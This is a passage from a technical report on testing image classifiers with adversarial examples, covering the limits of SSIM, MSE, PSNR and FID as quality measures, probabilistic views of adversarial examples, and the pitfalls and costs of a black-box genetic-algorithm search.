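Finally, add the same noise to a nearly flat patch, such as clear sky, with a variance of only 0.0001:

(2 × 0.0001 + 0.0009) / (0.0001 + 0.0010 + 0.0009) = 0.0011 / 0.0020 = 0.55

An identity that Hameed and György use makes the reason plain. Each factor of SSIM equals 1 minus a squared error divided by a measure of how much signal the patch already contains:

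luminance factor = 1 − (μ − μ′)² / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

detail factor = 1 − (variance of the perturbation) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

The squared error is 0.0009 in all three patches. SSIM differs because its denominator is 0.531 for the brightness shift, 0.0818 for the texture and 0.0020 for the flat patch.

Texture hides noise from people in much the same way. In the example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.2 for the gravel and 0.01 for the sky. When Wang and Bovik added noise evenly across a photograph, it looked severe on a face and other smooth areas but negligible in patterned areas. Their map of local SSIM scores showed the same difference, whereas a map of the pixel errors was uniform. A search that favours high SSIM will therefore add noise to foliage or gravel before the sky, though a slight change in brightness often lowers SSIM less than either.

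Images with the same MSE can have very different SSIM. Wang and colleagues started with a noisy version of the boat picture that had an SSIM of 0.30, then changed it step by step to raise or lower SSIM while keeping the MSE fixed. The highest SSIM they reached was 0.93, with the local structures of the boats well preserved, and the lowest was −0.54, with light and dark reversed in places. The perturbation, at a PSNR of about 14 dB, was far stronger than most norm balls allow, so this result shows how far the two metrics can disagree, not how far they usually do in a search.

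MSE and SSIM agree closely on many ordinary distortions. *Understanding SSIM*, a critical analysis from 2020, cites work by Richard Dosselmann and Xue Dong Yang that compared the two over a range of images, measuring MSE in the same small windows as SSIM. The match was between 0.93 and 1, where 1 means that one metric fully accounts for the other. *Understanding SSIM* takes this as a reason to doubt that SSIM is a model of perception at all. The identity above supports a more moderate reading, that SSIM is squared error adjusted for local brightness and contrast, and that it adds the most information where those vary.

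### Technical problems with SSIM

The adjustment for brightness penalizes small changes in dark areas too heavily. Adding 0.03 to a completely black patch gives a luminance term of 0.0001 / (0.0009 + 0.0001) = 0.10, although the same shift on mid-grey gave 0.998. Even a change of two brightness steps out of 255, which *Understanding SSIM* describes as hard to see, lowers the term to about 0.62 on a black patch. Wang and colleagues justified the luminance term by Weber's law, which holds that the smallest change people notice is proportional to the background brightness. *Understanding SSIM* argues that the law applies to a patch and its surroundings within one image, not to a comparison between two images.

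This matters for MNIST, where most of each image is black. A shift of 0.1, the full usual radius, would lower the SSIM of a background window to about 0.01. The excessive penalty may help there, since grey marks on an always-blank background move a digit off the data manifold. It doesn't have this benefit on photographs, where a night scene can score much worse than a daylight one for changes that nobody would see.

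Flat areas beside an edge cause a different error. A window that is half 0.3 and half 0.7 has a variance of 0.04, the same as the gravel, so the same noise scores 0.989 even though both halves are smooth. In a computer-rendered scene with noise of equal strength on both sides of an edge, *Understanding SSIM* found a band of very high scores along the edge. A search can add noise in such a band with little effect on SSIM, even though there is no texture to hide it.

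SSIM can also be too strict about very fine patterns. The same critique compares two versions of a portrait, one with an added checkerboard that alternately raises and lowers pixels by six brightness steps, and one with the checkerboard reversed. The two look alike at normal size, yet many of the local SSIM scores are negative. Corresponding pixels differ by at most 12 steps, or 0.047, which would be within the radius of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues use for faces.

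SSIM computed on greyscale images misses colour changes that leave the grey value the same. For example, raising red by 0.03 and lowering green by about 0.015 leaves the usual greyscale value unchanged, so SSIM stays at exactly 1. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99, and advises against using SSIM on colour images. Computing SSIM on each channel and averaging the three scores detects these changes, but dilutes any change confined to one channel. If blue scores 0.55 and the other two score 1, the average is 0.85. MSE, computed over all three channels, counts such changes in full.

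SSIM can penalize small shifts heavily. When Wang and Bovik moved a portrait slightly to one side, its appearance barely changed, but its SSIM fell to about 0.40. A slightly rotated copy scored 0.55, and a heavily JPEG-compressed copy scored 0.58. They recommend a version of SSIM that tolerates such movements, which gave the shifted portrait 0.93. This sensitivity matters little inside a small norm ball, because shifting a detailed photograph usually changes some pixels by far more than the ball allows. It becomes a serious problem for a tester who wants the alterations to include small camera movements.

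SSIM is averaged over windows, so a high score can hide local damage. If 5% of the windows score 0 and the rest are perfect, the SSIM is still 0.95. *Advancing Digital Twin Generation Through a Novel Simulation Framework and Quantitative Benchmarking* (2026) describes a similar problem with pictures of reconstructed 3D models, where large areas of background raised the score even when the reconstruction was poor. It addressed this by giving the background no weight. In an adversarial search, the lowest window score or a map of all the window scores would reveal a concentrated perturbation.

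Some programs compute SSIM using only windows that fit completely inside the image, which makes it especially insensitive to changes at the edges of small images. With the standard weights, the outermost two rings of pixels in a 32 by 32 image have less than 1% of the influence of a pixel in the middle. Those rings contain 240 of the 1,024 pixels, nearly a quarter. A search could fill them with noise up to the cap while barely lowering SSIM, though all of it would raise the MSE.

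Venkataramanan and colleagues found that widely used SSIM programs differ in the size and weighting of the window, how they treat borders, and whether they shrink large images first. The video tool FFmpeg uses an unweighted 8 by 8 window and moves it four pixels at a time, while the machine-learning library TensorFlow uses bell-curve weights. On one large collection of distorted pictures, the correlation between the programs' scores and viewers' ratings ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Sources also differ on the default window size in scikit-image, a commonly used Python library. Venkataramanan and colleagues give 11 pixels, and *Image Thresholding* (2026) gives 7. A threshold such as "SSIM above 0.95" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the program and settings used.

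A wrong setting for MAX can distort the results most. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 but the program assumes a maximum of 255, the constants in SSIM outweigh the other terms, and all three patches in the example score above 0.999. A tester can catch this error by scoring a visibly ruined image before starting the search.

Two other problems arise less often. Some versions of SSIM raise the three terms to fractional powers, which can interrupt a search because a negative structure term then has no real-number result. The usual power of 1 avoids this. The formula also leaves out screen size and viewing distance, as Reznik points out, so an image gets the same score on a phone held close and on a television across the room.

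### FID, a score for sets of images

Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a whole set of altered images with a whole set of originals. Huang and colleagues report it alongside the other metrics. To compute it, pass every image through Inception-v3, an image network that somebody has already trained, and record the numbers it produces as features. Then calculate the mean of the features in each set (m and m′) and their covariance matrices (S and S′), which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

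FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( S + S′ − 2(S^½ S′ S^½)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. FID is zero when the means and covariances match, and a lower score means the sets are more similar.

FID compares two sets of images without pairing each altered image with its seed, so shuffling the images within either set leaves the score unchanged. It also needs enough images to estimate the means and covariances. A search around one seed therefore cannot use FID to choose between two candidates, but a tester can compute it afterwards on all the images the search has found.

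## Using a quality metric in place of the local data distribution

MSE, PSNR and SSIM can rank the candidate images around a seed by closeness, but Huang and colleagues want to find adversarial examples that are probable among real images, which requires the probability of each candidate. They use a quality metric in place of that probability, and their reasons start with how they divide the data distribution.

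### The global and local parts

Huang and colleagues combine their global and local distributions into one. The global part settles the features of an image, such as a white 7 on a blue plate, and the local part settles the exact pixel values of one picture with those features. If z stands for the features and η_z for the region of pixel space whose images share them, the probability density of an image x is:

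p(x) = ∫ p_local(x | x ∈ η_z) · p_global(x ∈ η_z) dz

A tester can estimate the global factor because each compressed image has only 4 to 32 numbers, few enough for a training set to cover. The local factor is harder to estimate. Even with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a ball around a seed will usually contain none except the seed, so there are no other images to count. The encoder doesn't help, because it discards the fine pixel differences between images in the same ball.

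In the formula, a region contains all images with the same features, but in the search it is a norm ball. Treating these regions as the same is an approximation. For SVHN, the encoder reduces 3,072 pixel values to four numbers, so two images with the same four numbers may lie far apart. Two images in the same ball may also have slightly different features.

Huang and colleagues also give the local distribution two meanings. In their definition of robustness, it is the probability that each altered image arises from the seed, as in the 2025 guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*. When they introduce the two levels, they define it as a distribution that captures the perceptual quality of the images in the ball. The two can differ, since some PGD examples look fine but would almost never arise from camera noise. A quality metric is an obvious estimate of the local distribution only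 in the second sense.

### The objective before and after the substitution

Given a seed x with label y, the search should ideally solve this problem:

maximise J(f(x′), y) + α · p_local(x′) while no pixel value changes by more than r

J is the prediction loss, and the weight α sets how much probability counts against it. Since p_local is unknown, Huang and colleagues solve another problem instead:

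maximise J(f(x′), y) + α · L(x, x′) under the same limit

Here L is one of the three metrics, rescaled where necessary and with the sign of MSE reversed so that higher is better.

They call MSE, PSNR and SSIM "quantifiable indicators from different aspects" and say that these are not the true local distribution, but judge the replacement good enough for their purpose. In their discussion of threats to validity, they defend it by noting that the three metrics are typical measures of perceived image quality. That supports using the metrics to measure appearance, but it doesn't show that they measure how often the images occur.

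In a worked example, Huang and colleagues plot the local distribution with MSE as its indicator and find all their adversarial examples in the high-density region. As they note, this is unsurprising. Their search rewards low MSE, so it must end up where MSE is low, and the plot is therefore not independent evidence that the images are probable.

The substitution also changes the scale of the second term. The prediction loss, as defined, lies between −1 and 1, but densities in thousands of dimensions take extreme values. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 3,072 dimensions has a peak density of about 10^4918, which would make the prediction loss negligible. The logarithm of the density is far easier to handle, so it makes most sense to read L as a replacement for the log-probability.

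### What distribution each metric implies

Huang and colleagues don't derive the distribution that each metric implies, so what follows is this report's own analysis of the formulas. If a metric multiplied by some weight w is the log-probability of an image, the density is proportional to e raised to that product. In the table, d is the L2 distance from the seed and n is the number of pixel values.

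| Log-probability | Density, up to a constant factor | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| −w × MSE | exp(−w d² / n) | Gaussian, equally wide in every direction |
| w × PSNR | d to the power −8.7w | Power law, infinite at the seed |
| w × SSIM | exp(w × SSIM) | Wide where the seed is textured, narrow where it is smooth |

With MSE, the density is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on the seed. A change of a given L2 length lowers the probability equally whether it falls on sky or gravel, and whether it runs along the data manifold or away from it. This suits some kinds of camera noise. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mention steady background noise that affects all images equally, noise that increases in dark areas, and blur that depends on how fast an object moves. A Gaussian with equal spread in every direction doesn't describe the last two.

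A weight of w gives the Gaussian a spread of √(n / 2w) in each pixel value, where n is the number of pixel values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a spread of 0.01 requires a weight of about 15 million. A weight of 1 would give a spread of 39, and because pixel values run only from 0 to 1, the density would be almost flat across the ball. Huang and colleagues set α to 1 in their main experiments and treat it as a way to trade adversarial strength against closeness, without matching it to any measured noise.

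PSNR gives a power law, so halving the distance from the seed always multiplies the density by the same factor, about 400 when w is 1. The density grows without limit as the distance approaches zero. For a CIFAR-10 image, a w above about 354 makes the total probability near the seed infinite, so no such distribution exists. Since MSE and PSNR rank images identically, the difference between the Gaussian and the power law affects a search only when the search weighs closeness against prediction loss.

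With SSIM, the shape of the implied density depends on the seed. For small perturbations, SSIM falls roughly in proportion to the squared error divided by the signal already in the patch. In the earlier examples, this makes the implied spread for very faint noise about 8.6 times as wide for gravel as for sky. Far from the seed, the density levels off because SSIM cannot fall below −1, so only the cap on pixel changes or the limits of the pixel range keep distant images from taking up most of the probability.

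Under all three metrics, the seed is the most probable image, although with greyscale SSIM it ties with images that have different colours but the same grey values. Each density depends only on the seed and a few fixed settings. None was fitted to data, so changing the other images in the dataset would not affect them.

### Densities fitted to real images

Models trained on real images do not support the idea that probability peaks at the seed. Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2023), in *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics*, used PixelCNN++, a neural network that estimates the probability of small photographs, and found that it assigns higher probability to smooth images than to cluttered ones. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that the images with the highest density under diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by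 step, were cartoon-like or blurry. The estimated density closely tracked how small a picture's file became after compression. Under such a model, a slightly smoothed copy of a grainy seed could well be more probable than the seed.

These models also weaken the argument that the data are too sparse. A network trained on a whole dataset can learn regularities that hold across images, so it doesn't need neighbours inside each ball. Hepburn and colleagues estimated probabilities for about 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and for noisy copies of them. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) estimates probabilities for 50,000 ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels, and reports that greyscale images are markedly more probable than colour ones. A tester could now put a fitted log-probability into the original objective, but would first need to check that the model ranks nearly identical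 images correctly, because comparing different photographs doesn't test this.

The same work by Hepburn and colleagues gives the substitution some support, at least for metrics like SSIM. They added visible noise with an L2 length of 1 to each image, then calculated each metric's sensitivity by dividing the perceptual distance between the image and its noisy copy by the L2 distance. For plain L2 distance, the sensitivity is always 1. For five perceptual metrics, including a multi-scale version of SSIM, it varied with the image, and a formula with only two probability-related quantities predicted it with a correlation of 0.77. The estimated probability of the noisy copy was the best single predictor for most of the metrics.

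An earlier paper, *On the relation between statistical learning and perceptual distances* (2021), suggests why. It approximates the perceptual distance between two nearby images as

√( (x₂ − x₁)ᵀ W (x₂ − x₁) )

where the matrix W sets how much a change in each direction counts. W can differ from image to image, and the theory ties it to the image's probability, on the assumption that vision has adapted to common images. For MSE, W is the same everywhere and weights all directions equally.

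SSIM may therefore carry some information about real images that MSE lacks. But a metric's sensitivity around an image is not the probability of that image, so the finding does not justify treating an SSIM score as a log-probability. Huang and colleagues use MSE in their main comparisons because it gave better FID scores than SSIM.

### The most probable image is not a typical one

Even if the Gaussian were correct and the images reaching a model were noisy copies of the seed, a search that maximises the density would return unusual images. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. Nobody would ever see that sequence, because sequences with about 600 heads are so much more numerous.

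In pixel space also, most samples lie away from the seed. With a spread of 0.01 in each of 3,072 directions, the typical distance is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, and nearly all samples lie between 0.53 and 0.58 from the seed. The density is about 10^667 times higher at the seed than at the typical distance. But doubling the distance multiplies the enclosed volume by 2^3,072, and this growth outweighs the fall in density until the distance reaches 0.55.

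Nearly every sample from the Gaussian has a PSNR of about 40 dB, so an altered image at 50 dB would be much closer to the seed than almost any image the model receives. Raising PSNR above 40 dB gives an image a higher density under the Gaussian but makes it less typical of the samples. A typical sample would also break the usual cap of 0.03 on the change to each value, since about eight of its 3,072 values would change by more than that.

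The adversarial example with the highest density is still informative. Under the Gaussian, it is the one nearest to the seed. If it lies 0.05 away and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat there, about three in ten million noisy copies would be misclassified. A typical misclassified copy would lie about 0.56 from the seed, eleven times as far as the nearest adversarial example, because it would also carry ordinary noise in every direction other than the one that crosses the boundary.

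The estimate depends heavily on the spread, which a quality metric does not determine. Doubling the spread from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the share of misclassified copies from three in ten million to about 0.6%.

Experiments confirm that the choice of local distribution affects measured robustness. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, which shares an author with Huang and colleagues' paper, calls the commonly used Gaussian and uniform distributions "merely illustrative" because the real distribution is rarely known. Its method trains a flexible mixture of Gaussians to make a classifier fail as often as possible within the norm ball. At a radius of 16/255, one network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, kept the same label for 95.2% of its correctly classified images under uniform noise, 92.3% under Gaussian noise, 53.2% under the trained mixture and 0% under AutoAttack.

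Wang and colleagues propose the mixture as a way to estimate robustness cautiously when the tester doesn't know what noise to expect. It is trained to produce failures rather than to resemble real noise, so it does not describe how often images occur. If its shape were unrestricted, it could collapse onto one adversarial example per seed, and the estimate would then equal worst-case robustness.

### Adversarial examples as samples from a distribution

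Three papers led by Andi Zhang give the combination of fooling a model and staying close to an image an explicit probabilistic form. In the first of them, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, the density of an adversarial example is a product of two terms:

p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′)

p_vic ∝ exp(−c₂ · loss for the target label)  p_dis ∝ exp(−c₁ · distance from the original)

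The victim term p_vic is high where the model gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and the distance term p_dis is high near the original image. Taking the logarithm of their product gives a weighted sum of the same form as Huang and colleagues' second objective. If the distance is squared L2, which is n times MSE, the distance term is exactly the Gaussian derived above.

Zhang and colleagues sample from the density p_adv instead of maximising it. They use Langevin dynamics, which moves an image down the gradient of the combined loss and distance in small steps and adds random noise at each step. The noise keeps the image from settling at the peak of the density, so after many steps the image is approximately a random draw from p_adv.

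Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, extend this to attacks that accept any wrong label. They also use the distance term as the distribution over which they measure robustness, defined as the probability that a random draw from p_dis is classified correctly. This resembles Huang and colleagues' substitution, since a distance chosen for convenience again stands in for the unknown distribution of inputs. They prove a lower bound on this robustness, which simplifies to:

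robustness ≥ 1 − (average loss over p_dis) / (lowest loss of any misclassified image)

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, because the model gives its true label a probability of at most one half. If the average loss is 0.07, the model therefore labels at least about 90% of the draws correctly.

Training against this distribution gives a different model from training against the worst case. On CIFAR-100, the larger of two networks correctly labelled 67.1% of randomly perturbed images at the highest noise level after the new training, compared with 59.0% after training on PGD examples. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy was 17.3% after the new training and 24.0% after training on PGD examples.

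### Learning the distance term

In the product form, any distribution centred on the original image can serve as the distance term. The 2023 paper replaces the Gaussian with a generative model. For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on many shifted, rotated and warped copies of a single digit image. For ImageNet, they took a diffusion model already trained on many photographs and trained it further on the original image alone.

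The MNIST experiment used 1,800 adversarial examples per method, tuned so that people still recognised the original digit in about 90% of them. Examples made with the Gaussian fooled the target, a classifier trained to resist attack, 30.2% of the time. Those made with the learned term fooled it 100% of the time, but only because samples that failed were discarded. Transfer to other classifiers is a fairer test. Against a normally trained version of the same network, the Gaussian examples succeeded 17.4% of the time and the learned-term examples 61.4%.

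A learned distance term still differs from the local data distribution. The MNIST version depends on which changes the researchers judged to preserve a digit's meaning and how often they applied each one. The ImageNet version draws on many real photographs, but how far it spreads around the original depends on how long the extra training lasts. Neither version keeps images inside a norm ball, so a tester can no longer rely on a small radius to justify giving them the original's label. Each original also needs its own model, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is slow.

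In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) centre the distance term on a concept, such as one particular corgi, instead of a single original image. They represent the concept with a set of pictures in different poses and places, which replaces the image in the same formula. They prove that widening the distance term brings it closer to the victim term, provided that images drawn from the victim term lie farther from the centre than those drawn from the distance term. The two terms then overlap more, so more images can both fool the model and show that corgi.

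The experiment paired each of 26 animals and objects with each of 30 target labels, giving 780 attacks, and used the best of ten samples for each attack. The concept version made the model under attack give the target label in 97.8% of cases, compared with 59.2% for the single-image version. People judged that the concept version preserved the subject better, although it scored slightly lower on an automatic similarity measure.

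MSE, PSNR and SSIM cannot guide this kind of attack because there is no original image for a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The researchers instead used quality metrics that need no reference image.

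## Searching with a genetic algorithm when only the model's outputs are visible

When a quality metric replaces the local distribution, the score of each image in the ball is its prediction loss plus α times its quality. A tester who cannot see the model's parameters cannot use the gradient to increase this score, so Huang and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's outputs. They posted the method in 2022 and published it in a software-engineering journal in 2024.

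*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) had already used a genetic algorithm to attack image classifiers, partly because some defences leave gradient-based attacks without a useful gradient. One such defence compresses each image as a JPEG before the model classifies it, and another reduces the number of brightness levels. On ImageNet, GenAttack succeeded on 89% of images against JPEG compression and 95% against reduced brightness levels, compared with 0% and 8% for ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. GenAttack stops at the first successful image within its cap on pixel changes, whereas Huang and colleagues continue searching for images closer to the seed.

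### The two-step algorithm

The search maintains a population of altered images and scores each one in two ways:

F₁ = J(f(x′), y)  F₂ = J(f(x′), y) + α · L(x, x′)

J is the prediction loss and L is the quality metric, rescaled so that closer images score higher. The search then works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the seed, and add a random amount between −r and r to every pixel value in each copy.
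2. Compute F₁ and F₂ for every image in the population.
3. If F₁ is negative for most images, meaning that the model still labels them correctly, select parents by F₁. Otherwise select them by F₂.
4. Pair up the parents and swap a random half of their pixel values, which gives two children per pair. This is crossover.
5. Change some of the children's pixel values at random without leaving the ball. This is mutation.
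6. Combine the children and parents into the next population and return to step 2. Stop after T rounds, or earlier if the best F₂ no longer improves.
7. Return the m images with the highest F₂.

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues used a population of 1,000, up to 500 rounds, a weight of 1 and MSE as the metric.

Crossover cannot break an L-infinity cap, because each of a child's pixel values comes from a parent that is already within the cap. It can break an L2 limit, though. If one parent differs from the seed only in the left half of the image and the other only in the right half, each by an L2 distance of 0.5, a child that inherits both sets of changes is about 0.71 from the seed.

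Selecting by F₁ first makes sense because random noise rarely fools a model. By the earlier estimate, about one image in a million around a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 seed fools it, so a starting population of 1,000 will almost never contain one. In the runs that Huang and colleagues plot, the best image fooled the model in fewer than 200 rounds, and the rest of the population followed soon after. Selection by F₂ then improved quality until the two terms balanced. A slightly higher weight of 1.1 gave closer images with a smaller but still positive prediction loss.

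Huang and colleagues considered NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for problems with two competing goals. It returns a set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both goals. They rejected it because many of these candidates would be very close to the seed without fooling the model, and finding them would use up model calls.

### Why a single combined score fails

Huang and colleagues tried a simpler design that selects by F₂ from the start. As α grew, the adversarial share of the population dropped sharply to zero, whereas with the two-step rule it stayed at about 0.6 even for large α. Keeping α small doesn't solve the problem, because SSIM became high enough for their purpose only when α was large.

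The problem appears, for example, when we compare three images on a quality scale from 0 to 1: an adversarial image, an image closer to the seed that doesn't fool the model, and the unaltered seed.

| Image | Prediction loss | Quality | F₂ at α = 1 | F₂ at α = 3 | F₂ at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | +0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 7.2 |
| Closer, correctly labelled | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
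| Seed | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 9.1 |

At a weight of 1, the adversarial image has the best score. At 3, the closer image scores better than the adversarial one, and at 10 the seed scores better than both. A search that always selects by F₂ would therefore move back towards the seed. With two steps, correctly labelled images can still become the majority, but selection then returns to prediction loss and the adversarial share recovers. This cycle probably explains why the share stayed near 0.6 instead of reaching 1.

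*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) provides separate evidence on the weight α. Its genetic algorithm maximised a loss minus α times the squared L2 distance on CIFAR-10, with 500 candidates and up to 500 rounds. The table gives its success rates.

| Weight α | Success, pixel cap 0.1 | Success, pixel cap 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
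| 0 | 25% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 97% |
| 1 | 82% | 92% |
| 10 | 52% | 75% |
| 100 | 34% | 64% |

The fall at high weights matches the example. At a cap of 0.1 and a weight of 100, the best-scoring images were much closer to the seed than the images that fooled the model. The average best score was −290, which corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) pixel change of about 0.031. The successful perturbations averaged 0.051, only slightly below the 0.058 of the initial random noise.

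The rise at low weights is harder to explain. Zarzecki and Arabas attribute it to a moderate weight drawing the population towards small perturbations that cross the decision boundary. But at a weight of zero, all of the genetic algorithm's successes came from the initial random noise, and later rounds added none. A search for high loss alone should do better, so the low figures may reflect a fault in those runs.

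Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, prevent the takeover by scoring successes and failures with different formulas:

fitness of a failure = 0.7 × attack score + 0.3 × quality

fitness of a success = 1 + η × quality

The attack score and the quality both run from 0 to 1, and η is a positive weight of at most 1, so failures score at most 1 and successes at least 1. This rule applies to each image separately, so the search doesn't have to wait for a majority to change. The rule also ignores prediction loss once an image fools the model. A tester who wants the closest adversarial example may prefer this, but the result can lie so near the decision boundary that rounding its pixel values restores the correct label.

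Their experiment also shows that including quality in the fitness doesn't guarantee a natural-looking result. They used the algorithm to choose the settings of simulated fabric wrinkles, and measured quality with SSIM and LPIPS, a distance between the features that a trained network extracts from two images. One image classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 52% with random wrinkles and to 43% with optimised ones. The language model GPT-4o gave the originals an average naturalness score of 3.65, the random wrinkles 2.71 and the optimised ones 2.29.

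### Traps in implementing the search

The published description leaves several decisions to the programmer, and following it literally can make the search fail.

The prediction loss and the quality metric need comparable scales. Huang and colleagues mention normalisation and a change of sign but give no formula. The table shows the size of each metric before rescaling, for the initial noise in a search with r = 0.03.

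| Metric | Starting noise | Unaltered seed | Effect at α = 1 without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, sign reversed | −0.0003 | 0 | Almost none |
| PSNR | 35.2 dB | infinite | Outweighs any difference between two probabilities |
| SSIM | depends on the seed | 1 | Comparable with a difference between two probabilities |

MSE affects selection even less than the table suggests, because selection depends on differences between candidates. In 32 by 32 colour images with uniform noise, the MSEs of the starting candidates vary by only about 1.6%, or 0.000005. MSE could be rescaled as L = 1 − MSE / r², which gives 0 if every pixel value has moved by the full radius, about 0.67 for the starting noise and 1 for the seed. PSNR also needs an upper limit, or a candidate identical to the seed would have infinite fitness.

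The prediction loss is a second difficulty. It is defined as a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, yet Huang and colleagues report average losses of 46 for PGD and 32 for their own search on CIFAR-10. They probably used logits, the raw scores that a model produces before converting them to probabilities. If so, even a metric rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and given a weight of 1 would have little effect compared with the loss.

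A tester who receives only probabilities can still compute this version of the loss, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. But at a loss of 46, the wrong label is about 10²⁰ times as probable as the true one. A service that rounds probabilities to four decimal places would return zero for the true label, so the tester could not compute a finite loss.

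Selection can go wrong too. The paper sets each image's chance of becoming a parent to its fitness divided by the total fitness, which works only if no fitness is negative. At the start, nearly every prediction loss is negative. Two candidates with losses of −0.30 and −0.10 would have chances of 75% and 25%, which favours the worse one. Losses of −0.30 and +0.10 would give chances of 150% and −50%. GenAttack's crossover formula has the same flaw because it divides one parent's fitness by the sum for both parents, and that fitness is a logarithm that usually starts out negative.

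Subtracting the population's lowest fitness from every score makes them all non-negative. Two other selection methods work even with negative scores. Alzantot and colleagues choose parents with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each fitness and divides by the sum of the results. The genetic attack in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) uses tournament selection, which draws two candidates at random and keeps the fitter. A tournament depends only on which candidate is fitter, so the size of the scores doesn't matter. Under the proportional rule, however, candidates with fitness values of 40 and 41 would have almost equal chances, 49.4% and 50.6%, so selection would barely favor the fitter one.

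Proportional selection can also lose the best image by chance. GenAttack prevents this by always carrying its fittest candidate into the next generation, which is called elitism. Huang and colleagues keep the parents, but their procedure doesn't ensure that the best image is among them.

The last step can return images that don't fool the model, because it ranks the final population by F₂ without checking the prediction loss. In the example with a weight of 10, the seed and the correctly labelled image would both rank above the adversarial one. The tester should discard every image with a loss of zero or less before ranking the rest.

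According to the text, the search should stop when it reaches the maximum number of rounds or when fitness levels off, but the printed program continues until both have happened. The program also monitors F₂ while F₁ is still guiding the search. If only the first problem were fixed, a plateau in F₂ could stop the search before it had found any adversarial example. It would be safer to check for a plateau only after the switch to F₂.

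Finally, the candidates have to be valid images. The initialization step, as printed, doesn't clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, so the noise would make about half the pixels in a black MNIST background negative. Saving an image also rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels. A cap of 0.03 equals 7.65 levels, so a change just under the cap can round up to eight levels and exceed it. The tester should round the images first, then check the cap and the model's output again.

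### The cost in model calls

A population of 1,000 over 500 rounds requires up to about 500,000 model calls for each seed, or 50 million for 100 seeds. The total would be higher if the program used separate calls for the two fitness scores or scored the parents again each round. A tester who runs the model locally may accept this many calls, but one who pays for each call is unlikely to.

GenAttack used a population of only six. In a trial on 20 images, Alzantot and colleagues found that larger populations needed fewer rounds but more calls in total. Successful attacks took a median of 804 calls on CIFAR-10 and 996 on MNIST, compared with about two million for ZOO. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues. GenAttack had wider caps, 0.05 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, and did not try to improve an image after its first success, but it had to produce a specific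 wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

Searching over fewer numbers also takes fewer calls to the model. For ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues created the noise at a lower resolution and enlarged it to fit the image. This, together with a mutation rate that fell whenever progress stalled, cut the median number of calls from 97,493 to 11,081. Hu and colleagues had only a few wrinkle settings to choose, so they limited their search to 350 evaluations per image, with a population of eight. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) applies evolutionary search to the compressed features of a generative model instead of to pixels. Such a search needs a separate check that its images stay close to the seed.

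### Which metric gave the best images

Huang and colleagues tested the search on the same five datasets they used for seed selection. The CelebA faces were 64 by 64 pixels and the other images were 32 by 32. For each dataset, they trained ten copies of one network design from different random starting weights, which shows how much results vary between copies. But each dataset had its own design, so the effects of dataset and design are hard to separate.

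The first comparison used FID to measure how far the adversarial examples were from the originals.

| Dataset | Prediction loss alone | With MSE | With PSNR | With SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.185 | 0.667 | 0.668 | 0.875 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.736 | 0.138 | 0.131 | 0.679 |
| SVHN | 120.2 | 105.4 | 104.1 | 111.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4 | 65.7 | 67.4 | 76.3 |
| CelebA | 85.7 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 71.9 |

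Every metric improved FID on every dataset, with large improvements for Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA but a modest one for SVHN. MSE and PSNR gave nearly the same results, as expected, since they rank images identically. None of the differences between them was statistically significant. SSIM did significantly worse than MSE on all five datasets.

That is not enough to conclude that SSIM is a poorer guide. A metric's influence depends on how the program rescales it, so a weight of 1 may have penalized changes to the images less under SSIM than under MSE. A fairer test would adjust each weight until the searches had the same success rate and average prediction loss, and then compare the images.

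FID is a limited measure here. Huang and colleagues computed it from Inception-v3's features for colour images and from their own autoencoder's features for greyscale ones, so the MNIST and CIFAR-10 scores are not comparable. Inception-v3 usually gives 2,048 features, and images from around 100 seeds are too few to estimate reliably how so many features vary together. Scores can also change with the set-up, as when the MSE search scored 0.667 on MNIST in this comparison but 0.094 on random seeds in a later one.

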